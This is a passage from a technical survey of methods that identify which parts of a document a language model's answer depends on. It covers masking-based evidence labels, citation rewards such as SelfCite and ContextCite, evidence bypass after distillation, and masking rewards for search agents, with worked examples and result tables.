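The document is divided into n blocks, each holding one record or sentence. At every position, the model computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. To mask a block, Allchin adds −10,000 in every layer to the scores that positions outside the block give to positions inside it. Those weights fall to practically zero, so no information leaves the block, but the rest of the text keeps its place in the document.

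Let f(x) be the model's answer from the whole document, f(x_S) its answer when only the question and the blocks in the set S are unmasked, and y the correct answer. Then

block i is necessary if f(x ∖ i) ≠ f(x)

set S is sufficient if f(x_S) = y

These resemble DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics but give yes-or-no results. On simple lookups, masking the block that contained the answer changed the model's output in 98% of cases, and masking a random other block never changed it. Overwriting a record with filler gave the same result as masking it in all 200 examples checked.

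One document can contain several sufficient sets. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a procedure for collecting them. It repeatedly masks the feature whose loss lowers the model's confidence least, then builds a small sufficient set from the features masked last. It masks that set, searches the rest of the text for another, and stops when the remaining text no longer supports the decision. The procedure yields two sets if either of two facts is enough, but one set containing both if the model needs them together.

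### Two copies of one fact

Suppose the bridge document has the headline "Flood shuts bridge" above the closure, school and history sentences. With made-up figures, a model might assign these probabilities to the correct answer, yes:

| Text available to the model | Probability of yes |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.95 |
| Everything except the headline | 0.94 |
| Everything except the closure | 0.93 |
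| Everything except the schools | 0.91 |
| Schools and history only | 0.40 |
| Headline only | 0.90 |
| Closure only | 0.92 |
| Schools only | 0.40 |

Removing sentences one at a time makes the school sentence look the most important, with a drop of four points. As with MRD, repetition hides the real evidence, because the headline and closure sentences support the same answer and neither is necessary on its own. But each is sufficient, and removing both changes the answer to no. A useful label therefore lists two acceptable sets, {headline} and {closure}.

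Allchin trains the selector with a coverage loss that accepts any one set in the family. For acceptable sets S₁, …, S_m, let ℓⱼ be the cross-entropy between the selector's keep probabilities and the target "keep Sⱼ, drop everything else", averaged over the blocks. The loss is

L = Σⱼ wⱼ ℓⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(−ℓⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(−ℓᵢ/τ)

The temperature τ falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training, after which L is simply the smallest ℓⱼ. For the example, in natural-log units:

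| Sentence kept with probability 0.9 (others 0.1) | ℓ for the headline | ℓ for the closure | Final loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Headline and closure | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Schools | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

At first, the selector that keeps only the headline has a loss of 0.38, because the closure target still has a weight of a quarter. By the end, leaving out the closure adds nothing to its loss. Keeping both copies gives a higher loss, which is sensible under a length limit.

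The same pattern appeared in Allchin's experiments. Five small models, trained from different random starting points, looked up a value that the context stated once, twice or four times. The table shows how far the models agreed on which blocks mattered, measured as the size of the overlap between two models' sets of blocks divided by the size of their union. "Masking, all alternatives" means every block that preserves the answer on its own or, if no block does, every block whose removal changes the answer.

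| Copies of the record | Attention | Removal one at a time | Masking, all alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

(Agreement between models doesn't prove that a label is right, since they could all share a shortcut.)

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often real documents repeat their evidence. Of their questions about long PDFs, 19.5% had a copy of a required fact outside the marked evidence. In one report, a chart on page 7 gave a figure of 92%, which also appeared in the text of that page and twice on page 34. The researchers then masked evidence in documents chosen because they contained copies. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers masked only the marked region but became wrong when they masked every known copy.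 The test covered only 25 to 32 correctly answered questions per model, but the effect is large in all four. Anyone who masked only the marked region would have wrongly concluded that these answers did not depend on the document.

### Attention as a training target

Allchin's main tasks use 32 blocks of eight tokens, of which the selector may keep three. The answering models have only 10.7 million parameters. In one task, the context assigns several values to the same key, and only the last is correct. Allchin took the smallest set of blocks that received 90% of the attention at the position where the model gives its answer. For all five models, this set included at least one outdated record in every example. It averaged 13 to 15 blocks, depending on the model, while the set measured by masking averaged about 1.5.

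The models evidently retrieve every record with the right key and work out afterwards which is current. A selector that copies this attention learns to keep text that the answer doesn't depend on. Yet this did little harm to accuracy. The table gives the share of correct answers from the selected blocks, averaged over the five models:

| Task | Whole context | Selector trained on attention | Selector trained on verified evidence |
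| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single lookup | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Latest of several values | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Duplicated record | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Single lookup, four times the length | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Latest value, four times the length | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The two selectors tie on the outdated-record task, even with four outdated records instead of two. Attention apparently ranks the current record high enough for it to be kept. The gap between the selectors is clearest on single lookups in contexts four times as long as those in training. On these lookups, both selectors also score higher than the model does with the whole context, because removing irrelevant records helps the model.

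The gap between the two training targets is much larger on chained lookups. Suppose a question asks for the code in locker 4. One record refers the reader from locker 4 to locker 9, a second from locker 9 to locker 2, and a third gives the code in locker 2. Four of the five models learned this task, and each answered at least 98% of the questions correctly when given the whole context. Selectors trained on these models' attention averaged 37%, 48%, 93% and 98%, with single runs ranging from 36% to 98%. Selectors trained on verified evidence scored 99% to 100% on every model.

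On the worst model, the attention-trained selector always kept the first and last records and never the middle one. The model follows the references in early layers, at earlier positions in the text, so it may no longer use the middle record directly when it produces the answer. A model's accuracy on whole contexts does not show whether the selector will fail in this way.

The labels caused the low scores. With either selector's loss, training on attention labels gave 35% to 38% on the worst model, and training on evidence labels gave 99%. Good labels were not enough for a simpler selector, which scored at most 10% with any labels because it averaged the tokens in each record and could not distinguish "4 leads to 9" from "9 leads to 4".

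Attention does contain the chain. Allchin followed the strongest attention path backwards from the answer through all the layers, and selectors trained on the result reached 98% to 99%. Tracing the path takes one model run per document, instead of an extra run for every block. On the outdated-record task, however, the path still included an old value in at least 91% of examples.

Attention scores are also more useful when they are fitted to the effects of masking. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) fitted a weight for each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) to predict the effect of masking parts of the text. The weighted scores were about as accurate as masking each new document dozens of times, whereas a plain average over the heads was unreliable. Using the weighted scores to discard irrelevant passages improved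 answers on HotpotQA.

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, trained a similar set of weights for language models that choose among fixed answers, using scores from removing one passage at a time. On seven datasets, including MultiRC and HotpotQA, the learned weights' rankings agreed with human evidence labels better than the removal scores did. On one model, the gap was only 1.2 points where removing a single marked passage clearly lowered the model's confidence, but the learned weights led by 20 to 30 points where no single removal did.

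Some of those questions had duplicated evidence, and for these the learned weights avoid a real error. The model could answer others without the document, and highlighting the annotators' evidence for those is plausible but not faithful. Cheng and colleagues aim to find text relevant to the question, whether or not the model relied on it, and they regard it as a strength that the method finds evidence even when the answer is wrong. On MultiRC, annotators had marked the top-ranked passage as evidence for 85.3% of the questions that the same model answered correctly and 73.8% of those it got wrong.

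### Finding the evidence without annotators

In the experiments on small models described so far, the labels for "verified evidence" came from the program that generated the tasks. It knew which records determined each answer, and masking only confirmed that the model could answer from them. Allchin also devised a procedure that needs just the documents, questions and correct answers:

1. Mask each block alone and record how far the log probability of the correct answer falls.
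2. Keep the blocks with a fall of at least 0.25, largest first, up to the length limit.
3. If no block reaches 0.25, try each block by itself. Every block from which the model answers correctly becomes an acceptable set.
4. If there is none, keep the block with the largest fall.

The second step finds chains, because removing any link substantially lowers the log probability. The third step finds duplicates. In the two-copy example, removing the schools lowers the log probability by only 0.04 and removing either copy lowers it by less, so the procedure moves to the third step and accepts the headline and the closure separately.

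The labels matched the generator's on 87% of 8,000 examples and contained a sufficient set on 92%. Selectors trained on these labels scored 98% on chains, 97% on single lookups and 91% on latest values, close to the scores of selectors trained on the generator's labels. The order of the steps matters: a version that tried single blocks first reached only 66% on chains, because a model given only the last record often copies the code from it. Labelling 2,000 examples with 16-sentence contexts took 17 minutes using a 3-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

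The procedure fails when evidence is both chained and duplicated. Allchin built contexts with two separate chains leading from the same key to the same answer. Removing any one record leaves the other chain intact, so usually no record reaches the threshold. The third step then accepts final records that the model can copy from. The labels contained a complete chain in at most 6.7% of examples, although the models answered 82% to 100% of these questions correctly when given the whole context.

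This is the shortcut from the Korea example, and Lee and colleagues trained their model to avoid it. Allchin's model is frozen, so if it can guess the answer from the last fact, masking confirms that the last fact is sufficient.

### What the labels certify

A label from masking shows that a particular model answers correctly when all but the chosen text is hidden. Such labels are closer to measuring faithfulness than agreement with annotators is, because they depend on what the model does, but they do not show that the text supports the answer.

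Suppose the frozen model has learned from the bridge documents to answer yes whenever the schools are shut, so that the school sentence alone raises the probability of yes from 0.40 to 0.85. The third step then accepts that sentence as a third alternative, and the coverage loss rewards keeping it as much as keeping the closure sentence. The rationale would be faithful to how the model answers, but it would still be spurious. Allchin's lookup tasks don't test this case because they include outdated and irrelevant records, but none that predicts the answer without supporting it.

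Testing for sufficiency also tells us little when the model would give the same answer without any evidence. If it answers yes to an empty document, every sentence is sufficient for yes. Carter and colleagues' method then returns no evidence, which seems right, but Allchin's third step would accept every block. This could affect many items in MultiRC and FEVER, which have only two possible answers.

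Knowledge from training has a similar effect. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing a passage can show if a model took a claim from the supplied text or remembered it. Across six models, the scores ranged from 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. When a model remembers a fact or can find it elsewhere, removing one passage changes little, whichever source it used.

A sufficient set may not be what the model used when nothing was masked. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two regions state the same fact, masking one or both cannot show which one the model used. This matters less in a select-then-answer system, because the final answer comes from the selected copy.

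The result can also depend on how the unselected sentences are hidden. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) criticises methods that search for sufficient subsets after training because they rely on inputs unlike the training data. It instead trains the network to produce such a subset itself. Allchin checked whether the hiding method mattered by replacing unselected sentences with invented ones of the same length. In most tests, the results of masking and replacement agreed. But with conflicting facts, the language model Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of questions correctly from the selected sentences when the others were masked and 73% when they were replaced.

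### Pretrained models and natural text

Allchin repeated the lookups with pretrained models and sentences such as "The code for NARO is 4821." Qwen2.5-3B answered 99% of questions about conflicting facts correctly, yet gave an outdated sentence more attention than the current one in 58% of them. This is partly due to the attention sink, language models' tendency to put a lot of attention on the first few tokens whatever they contain. Excluding cases where an outdated sentence came first reduced the figure to 48%.

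The sink also explains much of the advantage of evidence labels over attention labels here. The attention-trained selector could pick two sentences and wasted one pick on the first sentence. Once Allchin excluded that sentence, the two selectors did equally well on conflicting facts. On single lookups with the Qwen models, the evidence-trained selector still led by 6 to 26 points.

The nearest test to ordinary question answering uses SQuAD passages of 16 sentences. Allchin replaced the answer in each passage with a substitute so that the model could not rely on memory. (These passages are counterfactual in a different sense from Plyler and colleagues' documents, because the edit serves to block recall and doesn't teach the selector what to ignore.) Masking identified the gold sentence in 92% of cases. The selectors then had to choose two sentences, and the model picked the answer from a list:

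| Text available to the model | Gold sentence kept | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole passage | 100% | 64% |
| Selection, trained on attention | 41% | 35% |
| Selection, trained on masking labels | 59% | 47% |
| Gold evidence | 100% | 77% |

The selector trained on masking labels is clearly better, but it still misses the gold sentence in two out of five passages, and the model does worse with its selections than with the whole passage. Allchin therefore treats the result as evidence about labels, not as a working system. If the model were right 77% of the time with the gold sentence and never without it, the two selectors would score 32% and 45%, close to the actual figures. This selector seems to succeed mainly when it finds the gold sentence, unlike the FEVER selectors that Chen and colleagues tested, which often led to correct answers without it.

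QASPER, a collection of research papers with questions from readers, is a harder test. Here the selector had to choose paragraphs before knowing the question, so one selection served every question about a paper. The scores are the share of answers preserved, among 234 questions that the model answered correctly from the whole paper:

| Share of text kept | Trained on attention | Trained on masking labels | Trained on annotators' labels |
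| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 25% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Selectors trained on masking labels beat those trained on attention labels at every length and come close to those trained on human labels at the two longer lengths. But keeping the annotated paragraphs themselves preserved 0.83 of the answers within a quarter of the text, and the selector reached only two thirds of that on papers it had not trained on. When Allchin scored all 658 questions, including those the model got wrong, the masking and attention selectors did equally well on the 89 yes-or-no questions.

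Masking also identified sentences outside the paragraphs that annotators had marked as evidence. In a pilot with 100 training papers, these made up 45% of the sentences it identified. Some may be real evidence that the annotators missed, and others may be text that the model uses for poor reasons, but the pilot does not distinguish between them.

KVzip, a compression method that uses no evidence labels, did much better than the selector on QASPER. It has the model repeat the document and keeps the stored internal values that receive the most attention while it does so. With a quarter of the stored values, KVzip preserved 0.86 of the answers, compared with 0.51 for the selector under the same conditions. However, it keeps different fragments for different attention heads, so it doesn't select a passage that a user could read. When Allchin used KVzip's scores to choose whole paragraphs, the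 share of answers preserved fell to 0.49.

Those conditions also weaken the selector's rationale. The model processed the whole paper before discarding the values for unselected paragraphs, so the remaining values could already contain information from the discarded text. The answer could then depend on text outside the displayed paragraphs, which is why the masked version is the better model for a rationale.

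The advantage over attention held in larger models, at least on artificial tasks. Qwen2.5-32B had to find one of several planted facts in a text of 16,000 tokens, and the selector again chose what to keep before seeing the question. When given only a tenth of the text, Qwen kept 98% of its correct answers with a selector trained on evidence labels, and 13% with one trained on attention. However, those labels came from the program that generated the test, and Allchin did not try to recover them by masking at that length.

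Correct labels did not stop the selector from learning a shortcut of its own. In one task, a log listed values for many registers, with a later correction for one of them, and the training questions always concerned the corrected register. A selector could therefore do well by keeping corrections. With a tenth of a 16,000-token log, Qwen2.5-7B preserved all its correct answers on such questions, but only 65% when the question could be about any register. (A tenth was too little to hold every possible answer, so some drop was unavoidable.)

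Every selector that Allchin trained failed on questions that require chaining two facts stated in ordinary sentences. Three pretrained models answered 81% to 95% of these questions correctly from the whole text, and they still answered all of those correctly when given only the two correct sentences. But the selectors did no better than random choice, even when trained on the correct pairs. They kept both sentences in at most 13% of cases, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 20,000 examples barely helped. The second sentence never names what the question asks about, so a selector has to read the first sentence to recognise the second as evidence. Many HotpotQA questions have the same structure.

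## Training language models on removed and altered evidence

A large language model doesn't need a separate selector. It can read the whole document, connect facts across sentences, write an answer and cite sentences by number. The cited sentences then serve as the rationale, but the answer may also depend on other sentences in the document or on what the model learned in training. The model could answer "yes" to the question about the bridge because the schools were shut, or because its training data covered the flood, and then cite the closure sentence.

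Training can make the citation more accurately reflect what the answer depended on, or it can make the answer depend more on the document. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other, because a faithful citation can still point to the school sentence.

### Finding the sentences that changed the response

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Contributive attribution identifies the text that caused a model to write a statement, while corroborative attribution identifies text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence is the contributive source, even though nothing in the document corroborates the claim. If the model answers from memory, the answer has no contributive source in the document.

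Their method, ContextCite, estimates how much each sentence contributed:

1. Remove each sentence with probability one half, and compute the probability p of the original response from what remains. Repeat with other random subsets.
2. Convert each probability to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower bound and so suits regression.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts these values from which sentences were present, with a penalty (LASSO) that sets most of the weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its score.

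In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because the response depended mainly on two of them.

Random removal also handles repeated evidence better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose a headline and the closure sentence are each enough to answer the question. About a quarter of the random subsets contain neither, so the linear model can assign each sentence roughly half of their joint effect.

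The usual cost is 32 to 256 model runs per response. The attention-based method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed later needs such runs only while it learns its weights. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the cost of measuring single removals, which normally takes n runs for n tokens. Their algorithm lets each token be partly suppressed and approximates the model's output as a polynomial in the amounts of suppression. It estimates the polynomial from derivatives in random directions, and runs the model directly for the few tokens where that estimate would be poor. To estimate all n effects with an error of about ε, it needs on the order of

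√(log(1/ε)) / ε

runs, however long the document is. They prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee holds only if the polynomial's higher terms shrink quickly, which seemed plausible in tests on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one, because it computes derivatives. The algorithm still misses repeated facts, because it estimates the effects of single removals.

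### A reward for citations

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to train a model's citations. The model writes a response in which each statement r comes with a set E of cited sentences from the document C. The reward has two parts:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C ∖ E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if removing the cited sentences makes the statement less probable. The hold is close to zero, or positive, if the cited sentences alone keep it probable. They are logarithmic versions of DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness and (with the sign reversed) sufficiency. In the sum, the probability given the whole document cancels:

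reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C ∖ E)

Suppose a model that has read the bridge document writes "The flood closed the bridge", with a probability of 0.80. With made-up figures and natural logarithms, the possible citations score as follows:

| Cited text | Probability from the cited text alone | Probability without it | Drop | Hold | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.39 | −0.06 | 1.32 |
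| Schools | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.03 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Closure and schools | 0.78 | 0.15 | 1.67 | −0.03 | 1.65 |
| Whole document | 0.80 | 0.08 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The reward is far higher for citing the closure sentence than for citing the school sentence. But it is higher still for citing both, and highest for citing the whole document. Any extra sentence that makes the statement slightly more probable improves both parts of the reward, so the method needs separate controls on citation length.

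Training works in five steps:

1. The model writes a response, and for each statement it samples ten alternative citations. About five remain once duplicates are gone.
2. The method discards citations of more than 384 tokens, unless they consist of a single sentence.
3. It keeps the citation with the highest reward and leaves the statement unchanged.
4. It forms a preference pair from the response with the new citations (preferred) and the original response (rejected). If the preferred response cites more sentences, it adds random nearby sentences to the rejected one until the lengths match.
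5. It fine-tunes the model on 2,000 such pairs with SimPO, an algorithm that makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

The length matching in step 4 was essential. On HotpotQA, preference training with matching raised citation F1 from 64.1 to 71.5, but without matching it lowered F1 to 60.5 and the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens. Even with matching, using 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000 increased the average citation to 195 tokens, and F1 fell back to 64.4. Chuang and colleagues suspect that longer training overfits to biases in the preference data.

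### Better citations, unchanged answers

The main test was LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of five long-document datasets, including HotpotQA. GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement and whether each citation is relevant. The starting model, LongCite-8B, had already been trained to cite, using 45,000 examples annotated by proprietary models.

| System | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
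| --- | --- | --- |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten citations, no further training | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Preference training, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| ContextCite, 32 runs | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 | 100.8 |

Preference training gives the full benefit of the best-of-ten search without running the search at the time of use. Some of the gain may come from longer citations. On HotpotQA, choosing the longest of the ten citations raised F1 from 64.1 to 65.1. Choosing by the drop alone gave 66.6, by the hold alone 67.0 and by the full reward 68.8, so most of the improvement there came from the reward rather than from length.

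SelfCite trains only the citations, so it can make them more faithful to an answer but does not train the model to answer from better evidence. Answer correctness on the benchmark was 69.6 before preference training and 69.8 after.

The benchmark also differs from the reward in what it measures. GPT-4o judges whether a cited sentence supports the statement (corroborative citation), while the reward measures how much the model depended on that sentence (contributive citation). The two agree as long as the model relies on sound evidence. If it had learned to answer from the school sentence, the reward would favour citing that sentence, and GPT-4o would mark the citation as wrong. The higher F1 therefore suggests that the model mostly relied on text that supported its statements. However, the candidates came from a model trained on supporting citations, and the reward can't select a sentence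 that none of the candidates includes.

This difference makes the comparison with ContextCite hard to interpret. ContextCite tries to find the sentences that caused a response, so it loses points whenever the model used a sentence that doesn't support its response. It also attributed the responses of an untuned model rather than LongCite's.

Chuang and colleagues also tried training without the annotated citations. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 11,000 examples with citations from ContextCite, then applied their own method. Citation F1 rose from 65.7 to 71.5, close to LongCite's 73.8. But answer correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6 in the first stage, perhaps because the training data contained no general instructions, and did not recover.

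### Answers from memory

Removing a sentence is much less informative when the model can already answer without the document. Suppose the flood was famous, and the model would give "The flood closed the bridge" a probability of 0.75 without reading anything. The closure sentence alone might raise this to 0.80, and the document without it might give 0.77, for a reward of 0.04. If the school sentence alone gives 0.76 and the rest of the document gives 0.80, its reward is −0.05. The gap between the rewards for the right citation and the spurious one shrinks from 3.37 to 0.09, and small differences in wording could reverse it.

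Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite, on models before and after training on a body of text. They measured how closely the rankings of the supplied passages agreed between the two versions, giving most weight to the top ranks. With LLaMA-3-8B, agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They also adapted the methods to label each passage as new to the model or already in its training data, and found that the scores could not separate the two.

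Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful, because the passage supports the answer even if the model has learned its contents elsewhere. By the definition in *ContextCite*, though, an answer that comes from memory should have no source in the document, so a falling score is correct. Users may want the supporting passage so they can check the answer, or they may want to know that the answer came from memory. SelfCite's reward provides little guidance for either purpose here, because every citation, including an empty one, scores close to zero.

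### Higher accuracy with less use of the document

Answering from memory does no harm when the document agrees with the remembered answer. To test what happens when the two disagree, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, edited documents from QASPER, a collection of questions about research papers. They changed the one fact that determines each answer, along with any other mention of it, and left the question and the rest of the document unchanged. They checked by hand that every edited document in the test set supported the new answer and no other.

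Their measure of failure is evidence bypass, the share of questions on which a model keeps its old answer after the evidence for it has gone:

bypass = P( f(q, D′) = a given f(q, D) = a )

Here f is the model, q the question, D the original document, a its correct answer and D′ the edited document.

They studied on-policy distillation, a common way to train a small model (the student) using a larger one (the teacher). The student generates its own response. At each token, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The main student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. Both received the same document.

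Distillation raised the student's accuracy on the original documents from 49.0% to 52.4%. On the edited documents, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 39.2%, and the bypass rate, the share of initially correct answers that the model retained, rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. These two rates cover slightly different sets of questions because the models didn't answer the same questions correctly at first. But retained answers also rose as a share of all questions, from about 9.8% to 18.8%, which is more than the extra correct answers alone can explain.

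Rewording the decisive passage without changing its meaning left the accuracy gain almost intact. When the researchers deleted the evidence, the distilled student identified the document as insufficient in 14.4% of cases, down from 22.0% before training. Simpler training on correct answers or on the teacher's written reasoning also increased bypass, to 23.7% and 29.6% respectively, though distillation increased it most.

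Memory seems to play a part. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student favoured the original answer before distillation when it had no document, and divided the questions into four equal groups. The bypass rates in per cent were:

| Preference for the original answer | Before training | Ordinary distillation | Paired training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| Second | 16 | 24 | 19 |
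| Third | 21 | 34 | 25 |
| Strongest | 29 | 49 | 35 |

Distillation added 5 points where the student had little prior preference and 20 where it had a strong one. This association doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers, but it is what one would expect if training had strengthened answers the student already favoured.

### Two documents for every question

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is based on the observation that, when each training question comes with only one document, a model can ignore the documents, memorise the answers, and fit the training data as well as a model that uses them. If each question instead comes with two documents that support different answers, a model that ignores them gets at most half of the answers right.

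The pairs also discourage answering from the school sentence, which is the same in both documents. Plyler and colleagues' counterfactual reviews discouraged the use of spurious text in a similar way.

Paired training distils on both documents and adds a loss on the answers:

L = Σ max( 0, m − s(a | x) + s(a′ | x) )

The sum runs over the two documents. For each one, x is the question with that document, a is the answer it supports, and a′ is the answer the other document supports. The score s is the average log probability of an answer's tokens, and the margin m is set to 0.2.

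Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.09 on the bridge document, and 0.60 and 0.38 on an edited copy in which the bridge stays open. The original adds nothing to the loss, because "yes" already leads by more than the margin. The copy adds 0.2 + 0.97 − 0.51 = 0.66, because "yes" is still more probable than "no". The copy's contribution reaches zero once "no" is about 1.2 times as probable as "yes".

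The table compares versions of the training on QASPER, with results in per cent. For the last column, the researchers prompted every model to cite paragraphs for each claim in its reasoning, and a blinded evaluator judged whether the citations supported the claims.

| Training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Bypass | Claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
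| Ordinary distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Distillation on both documents | 52.1 | 38.5 | 27.2 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers for both documents, no teacher | 50.5 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 63.8 |
| Paired training (both documents and the answer loss) | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary distillation, teacher shown the evidence paragraphs | 57.3 | 47.8 | 22.8 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary distillation, teacher shown the decisive passage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 | 76.0 |

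Adding the edited documents reduced bypass but did not improve accuracy on them. The student gave its old answers less often, but it did not give the correct new ones more often. The answer loss raised accuracy on edited documents by 4.2 points. Training without a teacher, on the correct answers for both the original and edited documents, came within 1.6 points of the full method on every reported result, so most of the improvement in using evidence comes from training on these pairs.

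Paired training keeps most of the accuracy gain and undoes about two thirds of the loss that distillation caused on edited documents. But the student still uses evidence less well than it did before any training. Bypass is higher, at 25.9% compared with 20.1%, and accuracy on edited documents and support for claims are lower. On a second dataset, PeerQA, and with a smaller student, paired training recovered 54% to 62% of the loss on edited documents. Both students are small by the standards of late 2026, and the experiments don't show how large the effect is in stronger models.

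Showing the teacher the decisive passage worked much better, although the student never received that hint. A teacher that sees the passage presumably produces better targets at every step of the reasoning. This version was also the only one to bring bypass below its level before training, and it used just one document per question. That result is consistent with the argument for pairs, which shows only that a model trained on one document per question could learn to ignore the document, not that it will.

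Xu and colleagues treat the highlighted passage as an ideal case because highlighting requires marked evidence, but they also used marked evidence to make their edited documents. On a dataset like QASPER, where annotators have marked the evidence, giving it to the teacher seems easier and more effective than editing every document. Combining the two is an obvious next experiment.

All these kinds of training target the answer, and those with a teacher also train the reasoning behind it. None rewards citations, which the models produced only during evaluation. Yet the share of supported claims fell by 12.8 points under ordinary distillation, so training that doesn't reward citations can still make the displayed evidence worse.

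### Edited documents with very little data

In *CoffeQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) use edited documents to distil a model from only 16 to 256 examples. They replace half of the ordinary examples with edited copies of the other half, so the total stays the same. GPT-4o-mini picks a new answer of the same type, such as another person or date, and changes the passage to fit.

An edited passage is useful only if the teacher follows it, so each one has to pass a test:

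CFD = [ L(A′ | Q, C′) / L(A′ | Q) ] / ( F1 + δ )

CFD stands for context following difficulty. L is the teacher's loss on the new answer A′, computed with and without the edited passage C′. F1 measures how closely the teacher's own answer to the question Q matches A′, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the teacher's answer matches A′ exactly. If the passage reduces the loss from 4.0 to 0.4, the score is about 0.1, which is good. If the passage only reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.4, the score is 0.8, which is worse, because the teacher could nearly predict the answer without the passage.

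Across five datasets, average F1 rose from 66.4 to 69.3 for a T5 student and from 66.2 to 67.7 for a Qwen2.5 student. A separate test replaced the correct answer in each passage with a random one of the same type. F1 on the replacement answers rose from 66.7 to 69.6 for the T5 student and from 49.2 to 53.6 for the Qwen2.5 student, which is direct evidence that the students followed altered text more closely.

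However, the comparison favours the new method. Both it and the baseline use the examples the teacher was least certain about, but the baseline has to use twice as many, and Kehelella and Dutta themselves found that such examples make distillation worse. A baseline trained on randomly chosen examples would have tested the edited passages more fairly. CoffeQA trains its students only on the answer, and they don't cite anything.

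Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, freeze the answering model and train a second model to suggest changes to the evidence. Their training therefore doesn't directly change the answering model's answers or citations.

### Rewarding search agents for using what they find

A search agent alternates between reasoning, sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so an agent can settle on an answer from memory and treat the search as a formality. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (CIPO), add a reward for steps that depend on the retrieved text:

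s = (1/k) [ log π(a | h, E) − log π(a | h, M(E)) ]

Here a is the agent's next step, which consists of its reasoning and any new query and is k tokens long. π is the agent's probability for that step, h is the history up to the search, and E is the retrieved text. M(E) is the same text, masked so that the tokens of the next step cannot attend to it in any layer. If a 20-token step has a log probability of −14 with the text visible and −30 with it masked, the reward is 0.8 per token.

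The reward doesn't distinguish between good and bad uses of the text. A step that repeats an irrelevant passage word for word would score very well, because it is much less probable when the passage is hidden. Guo and colleagues therefore combine this signal with a reward for correct final answers. They tested the rewards separately and together on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, over seven question-answering datasets:

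| Model | Reward | Relied on supporting evidence | Relied on irrelevant evidence | Answer F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | Answer only | 18.6% | 12.4% | 0.336 |
| 3B | Masking only | 43.8% | 31.7% | 0.393 |
| 3B | Both | 55.2% | 10.6% | 0.456 |
| 7B | Answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| 7B | Masking only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| 7B | Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

For the 7B model, the masking signal alone raised reliance on supporting evidence by 27 percentage points and reliance on irrelevant evidence by 18, though the latter grew more in relative terms (2.6 times, against 2.2 times). The signal alone thus taught the agents to respond to whatever they retrieved. Adding the answer reward made them selective, and reliance on irrelevant evidence ended slightly lower than with the answer reward alone.

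A control experiment on the 3B model confirms that the choice of text to mask matters. When the answer reward was kept but the masking signal was restricted to unsupportive passages, reliance on irrelevant evidence rose to 45.3% and answer F1 fell to 0.345. Restricting the signal to supporting passages gave an F1 of 0.448, no better than masking all the retrieved text, so identifying the relevant passages in advance did not improve accuracy.

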